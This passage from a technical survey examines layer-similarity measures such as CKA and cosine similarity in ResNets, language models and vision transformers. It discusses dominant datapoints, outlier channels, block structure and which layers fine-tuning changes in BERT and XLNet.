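A block could therefore begin at the layer where a large component appears and end where it disappears, even if the rest of the hidden state changes in between.

Nguyen and colleagues found evidence for this in their ResNets. In networks with a block, the first principal component explained a large share of the variance in the block's layers. A map of the similarity between first components looked much like the CKA map, and the block nearly vanished when they removed the first component from every layer. In networks without a block, the first component explained only a small share of the variance, and removing it changed little.

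### The images behind the component

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the large component to a small group of images, which it calls dominant datapoints. In a 164-layer ResNet, the distribution of test images along the first component had two peaks. Most images were close to zero, but some were orders of magnitude further out than the median. The same images were outliers at different depths within the block. In networks without a block, the distribution had a single peak, and the most extreme images changed from layer to layer.

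Dominant images also produced unusually large activations in the block's layers, and a few such images can supply most of the variance. Suppose 999 inputs have hidden states of length 1 in unrelated directions and one input has a hidden state of length 100. The squared lengths total 999 for the ordinary inputs and 10,000 for the exceptional one, so it supplies about 91% of the variance, which is enough for a CKA score of 0.999 in the calculation above.

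In one training run, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. This explains why the block's hidden states differed so much between runs. To check that the colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the original photograph had, while a plain white one activated it much less. The second network showed the opposite pattern. In networks for classifying tissue samples, the dominant images shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

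To test whether these images produced the block, the researchers recomputed the map without them. They ranked the test images by their position along the first component and left out the top 10%, without changing the network. The block disappeared in all three training runs of the 164-layer network that they examined. In one run, leaving out the top 1% was enough.

Blocks formed early in training. In a network of depth 110, the similarity map had some structure after the first of 300 passes through the data and changed little after the twentieth. The dominant images kept changing long after that, so a stable map did not mean that the hidden states had settled.

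Nguyen and colleagues also added a penalty to the training loss whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of its variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Depth 164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Depth 38, 10 times the width | 95.7% | 95.9% |
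| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | Depth 56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Depth 224 | 74.0% | 75.2% |

Shake-Shake regularisation, which combines parallel branches of the network at random during training, also eliminated the block. Random colour changes to the training images, smaller training batches and pretraining on other data weakened it. Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding that the block lowered accuracy, because each of these changes may also have other effects.

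In the earlier of their two papers, layers in a block could be removed with little loss of test accuracy. In the later one, however, the high CKA scores came from a minority of images, and without those images the block's layers no longer looked alike. For most images, then, these layers did change the activations, but in ways that probably mattered little for the classification. The block therefore coincided with removable layers, but it was not a measure of removability. The two may have coincided because a network with more capacity than its data requires develops both.

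### How far a CKA map can change while the network works the same

If dominant inputs can raise CKA between layers that otherwise differ, they can also lower it between layers that otherwise agree, as in the right-hand column of the first table. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. They take the centred hidden states of a layer and make a copy in which some of the inputs have moved by a distance c in one common direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

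ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/q · √D

where ρ is the share of inputs that stayed in place, m is the average of their hidden states, and q is the average squared length of all the hidden states. D is an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

CKA centres the data, so moving one input has the same effect as moving all the others in the opposite direction. For a single outlier among n inputs, ρ is therefore 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier of average length before the move, and an effective dimension of 100, the limit of CKA is 1/9,999 · 1 · 10, or about 0.001, even though the two sets of hidden states are the same for 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs.

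Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They moved the hidden states of a subset of the images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved hidden states with over 90% accuracy. Moving the hidden state of a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to move much farther.

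They then trained a small convolutional network to have a CKA map of their choice while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% when they trained the layers to be as similar as possible, and 85.4% when they trained them to be as dissimilar as possible. They also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with artificially similar layers, some of the images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. Training had created dominant datapoints, although the loss had no term for them.

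Davari and colleagues also removed the blocks from wide ResNets. In three networks of increasing width, accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3%, from 93.7% to 94.1%, and from 93.7% to 93.2%. They report similar results for vision transformers.

These experiments don't prove that published maps are misleading, because ordinary training does not optimize for a particular map. Davari and colleagues write that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together. But their results show that a network's behaviour can't be inferred directly from its CKA map, since networks with nearly the same accuracy can have almost any map.

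### From images to tokens

Nguyen and colleagues did not test language models. They write that these models need separate study because their training data are much larger and more varied. A large language model may lack the excess capacity that produced blocks in the ResNets, but it can have very large activations.

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, summarise earlier work that found extreme activations in essentially all sufficiently large language models that predict the next token. Massive activations occur at a few token positions, where the hidden states grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Outlier channels in these models also usually become extreme only for specific tokens or positions.

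Massive activations could have the same effect in a transformer as dominant images have in a ResNet. If one token in a text of 2,048 has a hidden state 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 83% of the variance, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 inputs. A CKA score over all tokens would depend mostly on that token. Mean cosine similarity would hardly change, because the token contributes only 1/2,048 of the average.

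By contrast, an outlier channel with a nearly constant value raises the raw cosine but not CKA, as in the earlier worked example with a constant coordinate.

| Source of the large values | Raw mean cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The same few tokens have very long hidden states in both layers | Hardly changes | Close to 1 |
| One channel has nearly the same large value for every token in both layers | Close to 1 | Hardly changes |

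Finding the cause of a block therefore requires knowing which measure produced the map. Leaving out extreme tokens is a good check on CKA, but it would miss a constant channel in a map of raw cosines.

### One channel in LLaDA-8B

LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, has such a channel. It starts from a masked text and fills in the missing tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Conzelmann and colleagues compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture but predicts the next token. They averaged the raw cosine over 128 texts of 2,048 tokens each. For LLaDA they used four partly masked copies of each text, though the results were similar without masking.

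Almost all of LLaDA's layers were very similar to one another. The early ones were nearly identical even when more than 15 layers apart. In Llama, the early layers were distinct and the later ones were more alike.

LLaDA's channel 3848 had a very high value at every position in the text, up to five times that of the next largest outlier. It persisted through roughly the first half of the layers. When Conzelmann and colleagues set this channel to zero in the similarity calculation, LLaDA's layers looked much less alike, though still more similar than Llama's. Doing the same with Llama's largest channel barely changed Llama's similarity map.

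This effect can be strong. If one channel supplies 90% of the squared length of the hidden state at two depths, and the remaining parts of the two states are perpendicular, the cosine is still 0.9, even though the layers have only that channel's value in common.

The researchers also set the channel to zero in the model itself and tested it on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, and on one problem about buying glasses it only repeated the word "buy". Setting Llama's largest channel to zero lowered its accuracy from 83% to 79%. LLaDA therefore couldn't work without the channel that made its layers look redundant. Conzelmann and colleagues think this channel acts rather like a learned constant bias.

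However, this experiment removed a channel rather than a layer. If an early layer writes the large value into the residual stream, the skip connections can carry it to later layers, and deleting one of those later layers might leave the value intact. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that every layer in the block is necessary.

Another experiment suggests that LLaDA's early layers do contain redundant weights. Conzelmann and colleagues set half of the weights in each model to zero. In one version they removed 58% of the weights in the first layer, decreasing gradually to 42% in the last, and in the other they did the reverse. LLaDA scored 8.4% higher when the early layers lost more weights, while Llama scored 8.4% lower. Their method for choosing weights protects those connected to the large channel, so the early layers could lose many others without the collapse.

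### Does the training objective cause the similarity?

Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA's similar early layers to its training objective. To test this, they trained two 160-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of text, one as a diffusion model and the other to predict the next token. They report the average cosine similarity within the first four layers and within the last four.

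| Model | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Next token | 0.818 | 0.829 |

The average for each group of four layers covers 16 cells, so it seems to include each layer's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Without those self-comparisons, the values for the first four layers would be 0.836 and 0.757. The difference in this pair is real but far smaller than the one between LLaDA and Llama.

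Neither the objective nor the outlier can fully explain the higher similarity of early layers. The small diffusion model had no outlier channel like LLaDA's, so the higher similarity of its early layers must have another cause. Conzelmann and colleagues say that the two small models differ only in their objective, but tokens in the diffusion model can also attend to the whole text, while those in the other model can attend only to earlier tokens. Either difference could explain the higher similarity.

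Like LLaDA, DREAM-7B is a diffusion model, but its developers started from the finished weights of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model that predicts the next token, and fine-tuned it on masked text. Its similarity map is almost identical to Qwen's and has none of LLaDA's highly similar early layers, which leaves LLaDA as the only large model in the study with them. The pattern a model acquires in pretraining can therefore persist after its training objective changes.

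Conzelmann and colleagues also disagree with a simple reading of the curse of depth, that similar layers have learned too little. They examined the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. In one theory of training, a few eigenvalues far above the rest indicate that a matrix has learned strong structure. LLaDA's early layers clearly had such eigenvalues, which the researchers interpret as overtraining. Their conclusion depends on that theory, but it raises a problem for cosine similarity, because a layer that has learned almost nothing and a layer with one dominant direction can get the same score.

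### Blocks as stages of processing

A block can also reflect a real stage in the computation, in which several layers handle the input in a similar way. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) claim to have found three such stages in language models. They studied GPT-2, the encoder RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on Wikipedia text. They compared layers using CKA with an RBF kernel, which bases the similarity of two hidden states on the distance between them. The resulting map had three blocks, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialisation.

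Their other evidence comes from fitting a linear map between the hidden states of consecutive layers and counting how many of its directions are strong relative to the strongest one. In GPT-2, this count was 683, 740 and 728 for the first three layers, fell to 323 at the fourth, and then rose at every layer to 756 at the twelfth. The sudden fall supports a boundary between the third and fourth layers, but the gradual recovery gives little reason to place a second boundary between compression and specialisation. RoBERTa's count stayed high throughout, so the compression stage is at most a feature of the decoders.

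Fu and colleagues recorded the states for these fits before the residual connection, so the counts may not describe the residual stream. The roles they assign to GPT-2's layers, such as syntax analysis, come from earlier research, not their own measurements. Most importantly, the main text reports no check of whether the three blocks remain after removing extreme tokens or channels. Their choice of kernel does not rule out the possibility that these extremes produced the blocks, because Nguyen and colleagues found that dominant images affected maps made with linear, cosine and RBF kernels, though the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks.

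In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) object that cosine similarity compares a token only with itself at another depth and ignores how the tokens of a text relate to one another. They build a tree for each layer by linking every token to the earlier token whose hidden state is closest to its own. They then count how many of the tree's connected groups of four tokens consist of four consecutive tokens in the text.

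In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of such groups rose from the lower layers to about the middle of the network and then declined. Shuffling the text reduced this share, so the result depends on natural word order. During the pretraining of OLMo2 7B, groups of three became noticeable first, and larger groups developed later, in the middle layers. A few massive activations can't easily produce this pattern, because each token contributes only one link to an earlier token. The middle layers of these models therefore seem to organise text differently from the others. But the share changes gradually with depth, which fits a smooth transition better than a stage with sharp boundaries.

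Sakajo and colleagues also use the trees to measure the similarity of layers. One of their measures averages the hidden states along the tree and takes the cosine of the results. Another counts the edits needed to turn one layer's tree into the other's. These two measures can disagree, because rotating all the hidden states of a layer leaves its tree intact but can lower the cosine to 0. A block in one map may therefore be missing from another map of the same model even when both are correct.

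*No Free Efficiency* (2026) warns that high CKA within a block of late layers does not make any of them an identity mapping, but treats it as evidence that these layers refine the features only a little further. The paper attributes this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the answer. That interpretation is reasonable if the similarity holds for most inputs, but a high score that comes from only a few inputs gives almost no information about how much the layers refine the features of the rest.

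### Telling the two apart

Whether a block comes from a few inputs or channels, or from a stage of processing, is something researchers can test with the same recorded hidden states:

1. Rank the inputs, or tokens, by the length of their hidden states inside the block. Leave out the top 1% and then the top 10%, and recompute the map. As a control, leave out equally many at random.
2. Set the largest channels to zero in the recorded states, without changing the model, and recompute the map.
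3. If the block remains, repeat the comparison on other data and with another measure, and see whether the edges stay in the same place.
4. Look for a change in the processing itself at those edges, for example in the accuracy of linear probes or in how tokens group together.

If a block disappears in step 1 or 2 but not in the random control, it comes from the inputs or channels that were removed. If it survives the first three steps, most of the data share the similarity, and step 4 then gives a reason to call the block a stage. Under this test, LLaDA's early block has a mixed origin, because removing the outlier channel eliminated much of the similarity but not all of it.

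The cut-offs of 1% and 10% are only starting points. In a sample of 128 images, Nguyen and colleagues found 2 dominant images for their 164-layer network but 14 for a wide 38-layer network. A better method is to plot the distribution along the first component and cut at the gap between the two peaks. Comparing kernels is another check. For wide and deep networks, maps made with different kernels looked very different at first, but none contained a large block after the dominant images were removed.

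Removing the first component is a weaker test than removing inputs because it could weaken a block that most of the data support. In a genuine stage of processing, the first component might separate two large classes of inputs, and the layers might share it because they all use that distinction.

The test identifies what produces a block, but it doesn't show whether the block's layers are functionally redundant. Checking for redundancy requires an experiment on the model's output, for these networks as well as for the blocks in vision transformers and the two groups of layers in fine-tuned encoders.

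## Similarity across depth in vision transformers

Convolutional image classifiers have similarity maps that divide into stages, but Raghu and colleagues found much more even maps in vision transformers. They compared four vision transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14) with two ResNets. In the transformers' names, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the width of an image patch in pixels. One ResNet had 50 layers and the usual width, and the other had 152 layers and twice the width. In the main comparison, all six models were trained to classify images from JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images.

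The researchers computed CKA for every pair of recording points, including the intermediate steps inside each layer. They used 10,240 images in batches of 1,024 and averaged 20 repetitions. Batches as small as 128 gave practically the same results.

### Even maps and staged maps

In the ResNets, the lower layers had little similarity to the higher ones, partly because a ResNet changes the resolution of its image grid and the number of channels with depth. A vision transformer has the same number of tokens and coordinates at every depth. Its lowest and highest layers were much more alike than a ResNet's, and its similarity map was fairly uniform apart from the fine grid that the intermediate steps produce.

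Raghu and colleagues also mapped the similarity between the layers of a vision transformer and those of a ResNet. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half roughly the next third. The top third of the transformer was less similar to any part of the ResNet. For ViT-B/32 and the 50-layer ResNet, about 60 recording points in the ResNet corresponded to about 25 in the transformer.

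Attention may explain why the transformer needs fewer steps. A convolution combines only neighbouring parts of the image, while attention can combine distant parts even in the first layer. Each attention sublayer has several heads, which draw information from the image independently. In the lowest layers of the large transformers, some heads drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image. Across different subsets of the first layer's heads, similarity to the lower layers of a ResNet fell steadily as the heads' average attention distance increased. The heads that attend across the whole image therefore contribute something that the early ResNet layers lack.

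### What the skip connections carry

To find out how the lower layers' hidden states reach the top, Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio

‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖

for each token and sublayer, where z is the vector on the skip connection and f(z) is the update that the sublayer adds to it. A ratio of 2 means that the update is half as long as the state. The ratios were much higher in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet than in a ResNet.

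The ratios also show that the skip connections mainly carry the CLS token in the lower half of the transformer and the image patches in the upper half. The cosine similarity between the skip connection's vector and the sublayer's update fits this switch. In ViT-B/32, most of the late changes to CLS came from the feed-forward sublayers.

This makes sense if the lower layers first process the patches and the upper layers then collect the result in CLS. Linear probes support that interpretation. Up to the last several layers, a probe on the average of all tokens was as accurate as a probe on CLS alone. After that, the accuracy of the probe on the average stopped improving. The patch tokens also retained information about their position, and in the final layer most of them were still most similar to their own part of the image.

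When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer to classify images from the average of its patch tokens, without CLS, the final tokens were less closely tied to their positions than in the standard model, and a single one could classify an image nearly as well as all of them together. The small updates to patch tokens in the upper half of the standard model may therefore be partly due to CLS, which represents the class so that the patch tokens don't have to.

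### Removing a skip connection

High norm ratios are consistent with the skip connections causing the uniform map, but don't prove that they do. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained several transformers, each with the skip connections removed from a different layer. In each model, the map split at that layer. The layers below it were similar to one another, as were the layers above it, but there was very little similarity between the two groups. Removing the connections from a middle layer lowered performance by 4%.

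The skip-connection experiment is stronger evidence than the original map, which has several possible explanations. In the experiment, the similarity broke wherever the researchers removed a skip connection. If different layers independently computed similar features because they process the same images, the similarity should have survived. The break was not guaranteed, since very wide convolutional networks can develop blocks of similar layers even without residual connections.

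The experiment shows that a transformer can keep most of its performance when its lower and upper layers have little in common, but not that the similar layers were redundant. Each model was trained without the connection, so its other layers could adapt, and the result doesn't show what would happen if the connection were removed from a trained model. A skip connection would also carry the large activations of a few dominant images, so we can't tell from the split how many images the similarity applies to.

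Skip connections alone don't guarantee a uniform similarity map either. MLP-Mixer has them, but it exchanges information between patches through ordinary feed-forward networks instead of attention. In a preliminary test, Raghu and colleagues found that its maps had two blocks, a small one at the bottom and a larger one above it, regardless of the model's size.

### Other ways of training

Whether a vision transformer's layers count as uniform depends on what they are compared with. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare the layers within each of three ViT-B models, and described the ordinary classifier as the one whose layers varied greatly. Its scores ranged from about 0.5 to 1, so the layers of a vision transformer are not always nearly the same. The other two models were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images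 without labels. SimMIM, which learned to fill in hidden parts of an image, had scores of about 0.9 to 1 throughout. MoCo v3 showed a similar pattern, although it learned by contrastive training, which makes the model give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images.

Xie and colleagues also shuffled the layers of pretrained models before fine-tuning them. On locating people's joints in images, the score fell from 75.5 to 75.2 for the masked-image model and from 75.8 to 74.9 for the classifier. On estimating distances, the error rose from 0.382 to 0.434 for the masked-image model and from 0.376 to 0.443 for the classifier. The masked-image model, whose layers are more similar, declined less on both tasks. But fine-tuning can repair some of the damage, so the experiment mainly measures how useful the shuffled weights are as a starting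 point.

A different experiment gives the opposite impression. Using Swin Transformer V2, a vision transformer that reduces its resolution in stages, Xie and colleagues removed layers from the top before fine-tuning. Removing two to eight layers improved the classifier's score for locating joints and hardly affected its distance estimates. The masked-image model did not benefit in this way. If uniformity meant that layers were removable, the masked-image model should have been easier to shorten. (The maps come from a different architecture, so this comparison is only indirect.)

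Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, measured the cosine similarity between tokens before and after each attention sublayer. In the later layers, this similarity was higher for MoCo v3, a contrastive model, than for SimMIM. They concluded that making a contrastive model deeper only adds redundant modules.

Their other results don't fit well with that conclusion. In the later layers of MoCo v3, attention was almost the same for every patch in an image, so it added nearly the same vector to all of them. This hardly changed the distances between patches of one image, but it moved different images apart, which made them easier to classify. Although the later layers change each token's direction relatively little, Park and colleagues also found that these layers matter most in contrastive models.

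### Comparing the self-supervised models with each other

Two models can each have a uniform similarity map and still represent images differently. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared MoCo v3 and DINO, which learn to match different views of an image, with MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches. All three were ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet. MoCo v3 and DINO were similar at each layer except the last three. MAE was much less similar to both. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the other two models, and the rest resembled their second half.

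The results for a smaller model agree with this. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) compares pretrained ViT-Tiny models with a supervised classifier. The contrastive models matched the classifier at almost every depth, but the masked-image models matched it only in the lower layers.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) reports the opposite for MAE's last layer, which was highly similar to those of DINO and MoCo for both the CLS token and the image patches. The disagreement is hard to resolve from the maps alone, but the choice of recording points may partly explain it. Shekhar and colleagues included normalisation and attention steps, which differed far more between MAE and MoCo v3 than the feed-forward steps did.

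Shekhar and colleagues also tested how well a linear classifier could predict ImageNet classes from the CLS token. For MAE, accuracy was 67.7% with the final layer and 70.1% with all layers. For DINO, it fell from 77.8% to 77.2% when they added the other layers. MAE's intermediate layers therefore contained information about the image's class that a linear classifier could not get from the final layer alone.

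### Blocks that a few repeated layers can imitate

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) found block structure in a wide range of vision transformers. The paper measured similarity as the cosine between each token's hidden states at two depths, so a few tokens with extremely long or short hidden-state vectors can't have produced the blocks, although an outlier channel could have. It then tested whether the layers in a block perform the same kind of computation. The hypothesis is that a few layers, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce all the hidden states of the original model.

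The blocks come from an algorithm that divides the stack into k runs of consecutive layers. It computes the average similarity within each run and picks the division with the highest total. The algorithm returns k runs for any similarity map, even one that fades smoothly, so the boundaries alone aren't evidence of real stages.

For each run of layers, Jacobs and colleagues trained one layer to imitate the run when applied repeatedly. They call the resulting model Raptor. They began by giving the layer the original model's hidden state at each step, then gradually switched it to its own output. Finally, they connected all the repeated layers and trained them together. The gradual switch was essential, because when the original model's states were used throughout training, the three-layer version reached only 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Small errors accumulated when it had to run on its own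 output.

The main test used DINOv2, a self-supervised model whose base size has 12 layers. For k = 2, the algorithm split the model into layers 1–7 and 8–12. For k = 3, it split the second group into layers 8–10 and 11–12, and for k = 4, it also split the first group into layers 1–4 and 5–7. The researchers kept Raptor's and DINOv2's layers fixed and trained only the output heads for three tasks.

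| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Error in estimating distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 different layers | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 different layers | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 different layers | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

With two different layers, Raptor kept 96% of the base model's accuracy on ImageNet. It did less well at segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) and at estimating distances. On these tasks, even with four different layers, it did worse than the small DINOv2. The imitation is therefore good enough to name the main object but loses some spatial detail. A small additional network rescales the repeated layers' outputs according to depth, so the layers aren't completely identical at each step. In the step-by-step development of the three-layer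 version, this rescaling added 2.5 percentage points.

Raptor applies a layer 12 times, just as DINOv2 does, and takes about as long to run. The experiment shows that many of the layers can share their weights after retraining, but not that any of them can be left out.

### How good is the evidence for the blocks?

On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Jacobs and colleagues compared their algorithm's boundaries with 10 random divisions of the layers into consecutive runs. Raptor's accuracy was often more than one standard deviation higher with the algorithm's boundaries, which suggests that the choice of boundaries matters.

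A test on DINOv2 itself gives better evidence. When one, two or three of its layers were replaced with copies of other layers, accuracy held up if the copies came from the same block and collapsed if they came from a different one. Layers in the same block are closer together on average, which could explain some of the difference, but the result connects the map to what the layers do.

In a control experiment, Raptor imitated the hidden states of an untrained vision transformer even better than those of a trained one, and removing the skip connections from the untrained network made the imitation only slightly worse. Successful imitation therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to repeat a computation. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the structure comes partly from the architecture and partly from training.

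Training can increase the similarity between layers. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training, a higher chance of skipping made the layers more similar, Raptor's imitation more accurate and classification better, up to the point where training became unstable. This is probably because random skipping favours layers whose output the following layers can use whether or not a neighbouring layer was skipped.

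### Stages without separate layers

In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models from scratch with only one layer. The small and base versions apply that layer 12 times and the large version applies it 24 times, so they do as much computation as the standard small, base and large models.

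| Size | Coordinates per hidden state | Accuracy with separate layers | Accuracy with one repeated layer | Parameters, separate and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 78.2% | 68.1% | 22.0 and 2.5 million |
| Base | 768 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 86.6 and 8.6 million |
| Large | 1,024 | 80.8% | 80.5% | 304.3 and 14.6 million |

Wide models lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet, but the small model lost 10 percentage points. Repeating its layer more often during training did not close the gap.

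The repeated layer still went through stages. In the base model, accuracy was low if processing stopped at any of the early steps, and rose sharply after about the sixth. Attention located the main object best around the middle steps and less well after that, while classification kept improving. Byra and colleagues also measured how much each direction in the weight matrices mattered at each step. The important directions stayed fairly stable for image patches but changed more for CLS, with a marked reorganisation in the feed-forward sublayer around steps 8 and 9.

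A stage of processing therefore doesn't require its own weights, because the same layer can do different work on a different hidden state. So a block boundary in a similarity map isn't enough to show that the layers on either side of it differ. In DINOv2, the evidence that they differ comes from the swapping test.

### How a map can be uniform and have blocks

A simple example shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose that, in a 12-layer model, 80% of each hidden state's squared length comes from a part that skip connections carry unchanged through every layer. The other 20% points in one direction in layers 1–7 and in a perpendicular direction in layers 8–12. The cosine is then 1 within each group and 0.8 between them. This map looks uniform next to that of a ResNet whose lowest and highest layers have a similarity of 0.2, but it shows two sharply separated blocks on a colour scale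 from 0.8 to 1. If training without a skip connection at layer 8 stopped the common part from passing through that layer, the similarity between the groups could fall to 0.

The studies also differ in method. Raghu and colleagues used CKA on mostly supervised models and included the steps inside each layer, while Jacobs and colleagues used the cosine of individual tokens in models with a variety of training objectives. But CKA can also show blocks. *ViT-Split* (2025) uses it and finds an early and a late group of layers in DINOv2, in a large MAE and in SAM, an image segmentation model. It interprets the early group as extracting simple features and the late group as adapting them to the training task.

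The boundary is sharper in some models than in others. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) correlates patch representations at different depths over 5,000 images. DINOv2's representations changed more smoothly across the middle layers than those of a supervised vision transformer.

Layer similarity also depends on the images. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) examines CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by measuring how much information two layers share. For photographs of objects, the layers formed two main blocks. For two kinds of texture image, all the layers above the input were similar. The same model's similarity map can therefore show blocks or be nearly uniform, depending on whether the images contain anything further for the upper layers to distinguish.

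### Vision transformers after fine-tuning

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of their models pretrained on JFT-300M before and after fine-tuning. The hidden states changed little for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the pretraining images. They changed more for satellite images and for retinal photographs used to detect eye disease. For every dataset and model size, the first four or five layers stayed very similar to their pretrained versions.

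These layers also need the least data to learn. When trained on only 3% of JFT-300M, the lower layers already resembled those of a model trained on the whole collection, while the higher layers needed far more images. Early features that are the same for a small dataset and a large one are probably useful for many tasks, so fine-tuning would not need to change them much.

Some pretraining objectives make a larger reorganisation necessary. When Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned MAE to classify images, its hidden states became highly similar to those of a MoCo v3 model that had not been fine-tuned. The two models had differed most in their attention sublayers, and those in layers 3–10 became very similar. Adding the CLS tokens of intermediate layers no longer improved a linear classifier, because the class information was now available in the last layer. MAE had not learned to classify images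 during pretraining, so fine-tuning had to change both how its middle layers combined information and what its top layers did with the result.

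## Which layers fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning usually leaves BERT's lower layers close to their pretrained state and changes the upper ones most, much as it does in vision transformers. How far down the change reaches depends on the task. The pattern has more exceptions in GPT-style models, which researchers have compared this way more recently.

Researchers measure the change by running the same inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the hidden states at each layer. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, each hidden-state coordinate probably has much the same role in both versions, so cosine similarity is a reasonable choice. Studies of encoders have mostly used RSA or CKA, which don't need that assumption.

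### BERT on three tasks

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on three tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In dependency parsing, it works out a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on.

Besides the RSA comparison of hidden states, two experiments measured performance. The first froze the bottom layers, keeping their weights fixed during fine-tuning. The second truncated the model, sent a lower layer's hidden state straight to the output head, and fine-tuned what was left.

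| Task | Where the hidden states diverge | When freezing from the bottom up lowers performance | Layers needed after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Near the top, with a similarity of 0.84 at the second-to-last layer | When it reaches the last two layers | 3 |
| SQuAD | Above layer 7 | When three layers or fewer can still change | 5 |
| Dependency parsing | From layers 4 and 5 | Earlier than for the other tasks | More than for the other tasks |

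The tasks are in the same order in all three columns, which is good evidence that RSA measured something relevant to performance. The truncation figures are approximate. According to the caption of the plot they come from, MNLI and SQuAD approach full performance by layer 6. The final layer is a special case because its hidden states depend heavily on the form of the output. The MNLI model predicts from CLS alone, while the other two need an output for individual tokens.

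Fine-tuning for parsing changes more of BERT than one might expect, since earlier research had found much of a sentence's grammar in the pretrained hidden states. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a dependency tree takes several layers because the structure is hierarchical. They leave open how to reconcile this with the earlier findings.

The RSA scores in the table were computed on single sentences from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning changes BERT most on text like the fine-tuning data, so the MNLI model changed more on MNLI's own sentence pairs than its score of 0.84 indicates, though still mostly in the top layers. The choice of text may also explain some of the gap between MNLI and SQuAD, since SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia and MNLI's sentences come from many genres.

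Fine-tuning can change the hidden states a lot without removing the information they held before. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden states to predict eight kinds of linguistic label, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. After fine-tuning, the biggest drop in any of these scores was 2.9 points, whereas a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained model. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for identifying phrases by more than 4 points.

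### BERT and XLNet on four tasks

Wu and colleagues used linear CKA instead of RSA and also found that the top layers changed most. They fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on MNLI and three other tasks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing; and in SST-2, whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion.

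The attention weights also changed most in the top layers, where they diverged between models tuned on different tasks. In the bottom layers, they stayed similar even between these models.

Fine-tuning specialised the top layers more in XLNet than in BERT. When XLNet was tuned on one task, its top layers became very unlike any layer of the XLNet models tuned on other tasks. In BERT, only SST-2 stood out, changing the top layers more than the other tasks did. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because SST-2 uses single sentences, while the other three tasks use sentence pairs.

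They then tested whether the layers that changed little could stay fixed, by freezing either the bottom or the top six layers throughout fine-tuning.

| Model | Frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| BERT | Bottom six | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| BERT | Top six | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |
| XLNet | None | 93.92 | 85.97 | 90.35 | 90.55 |
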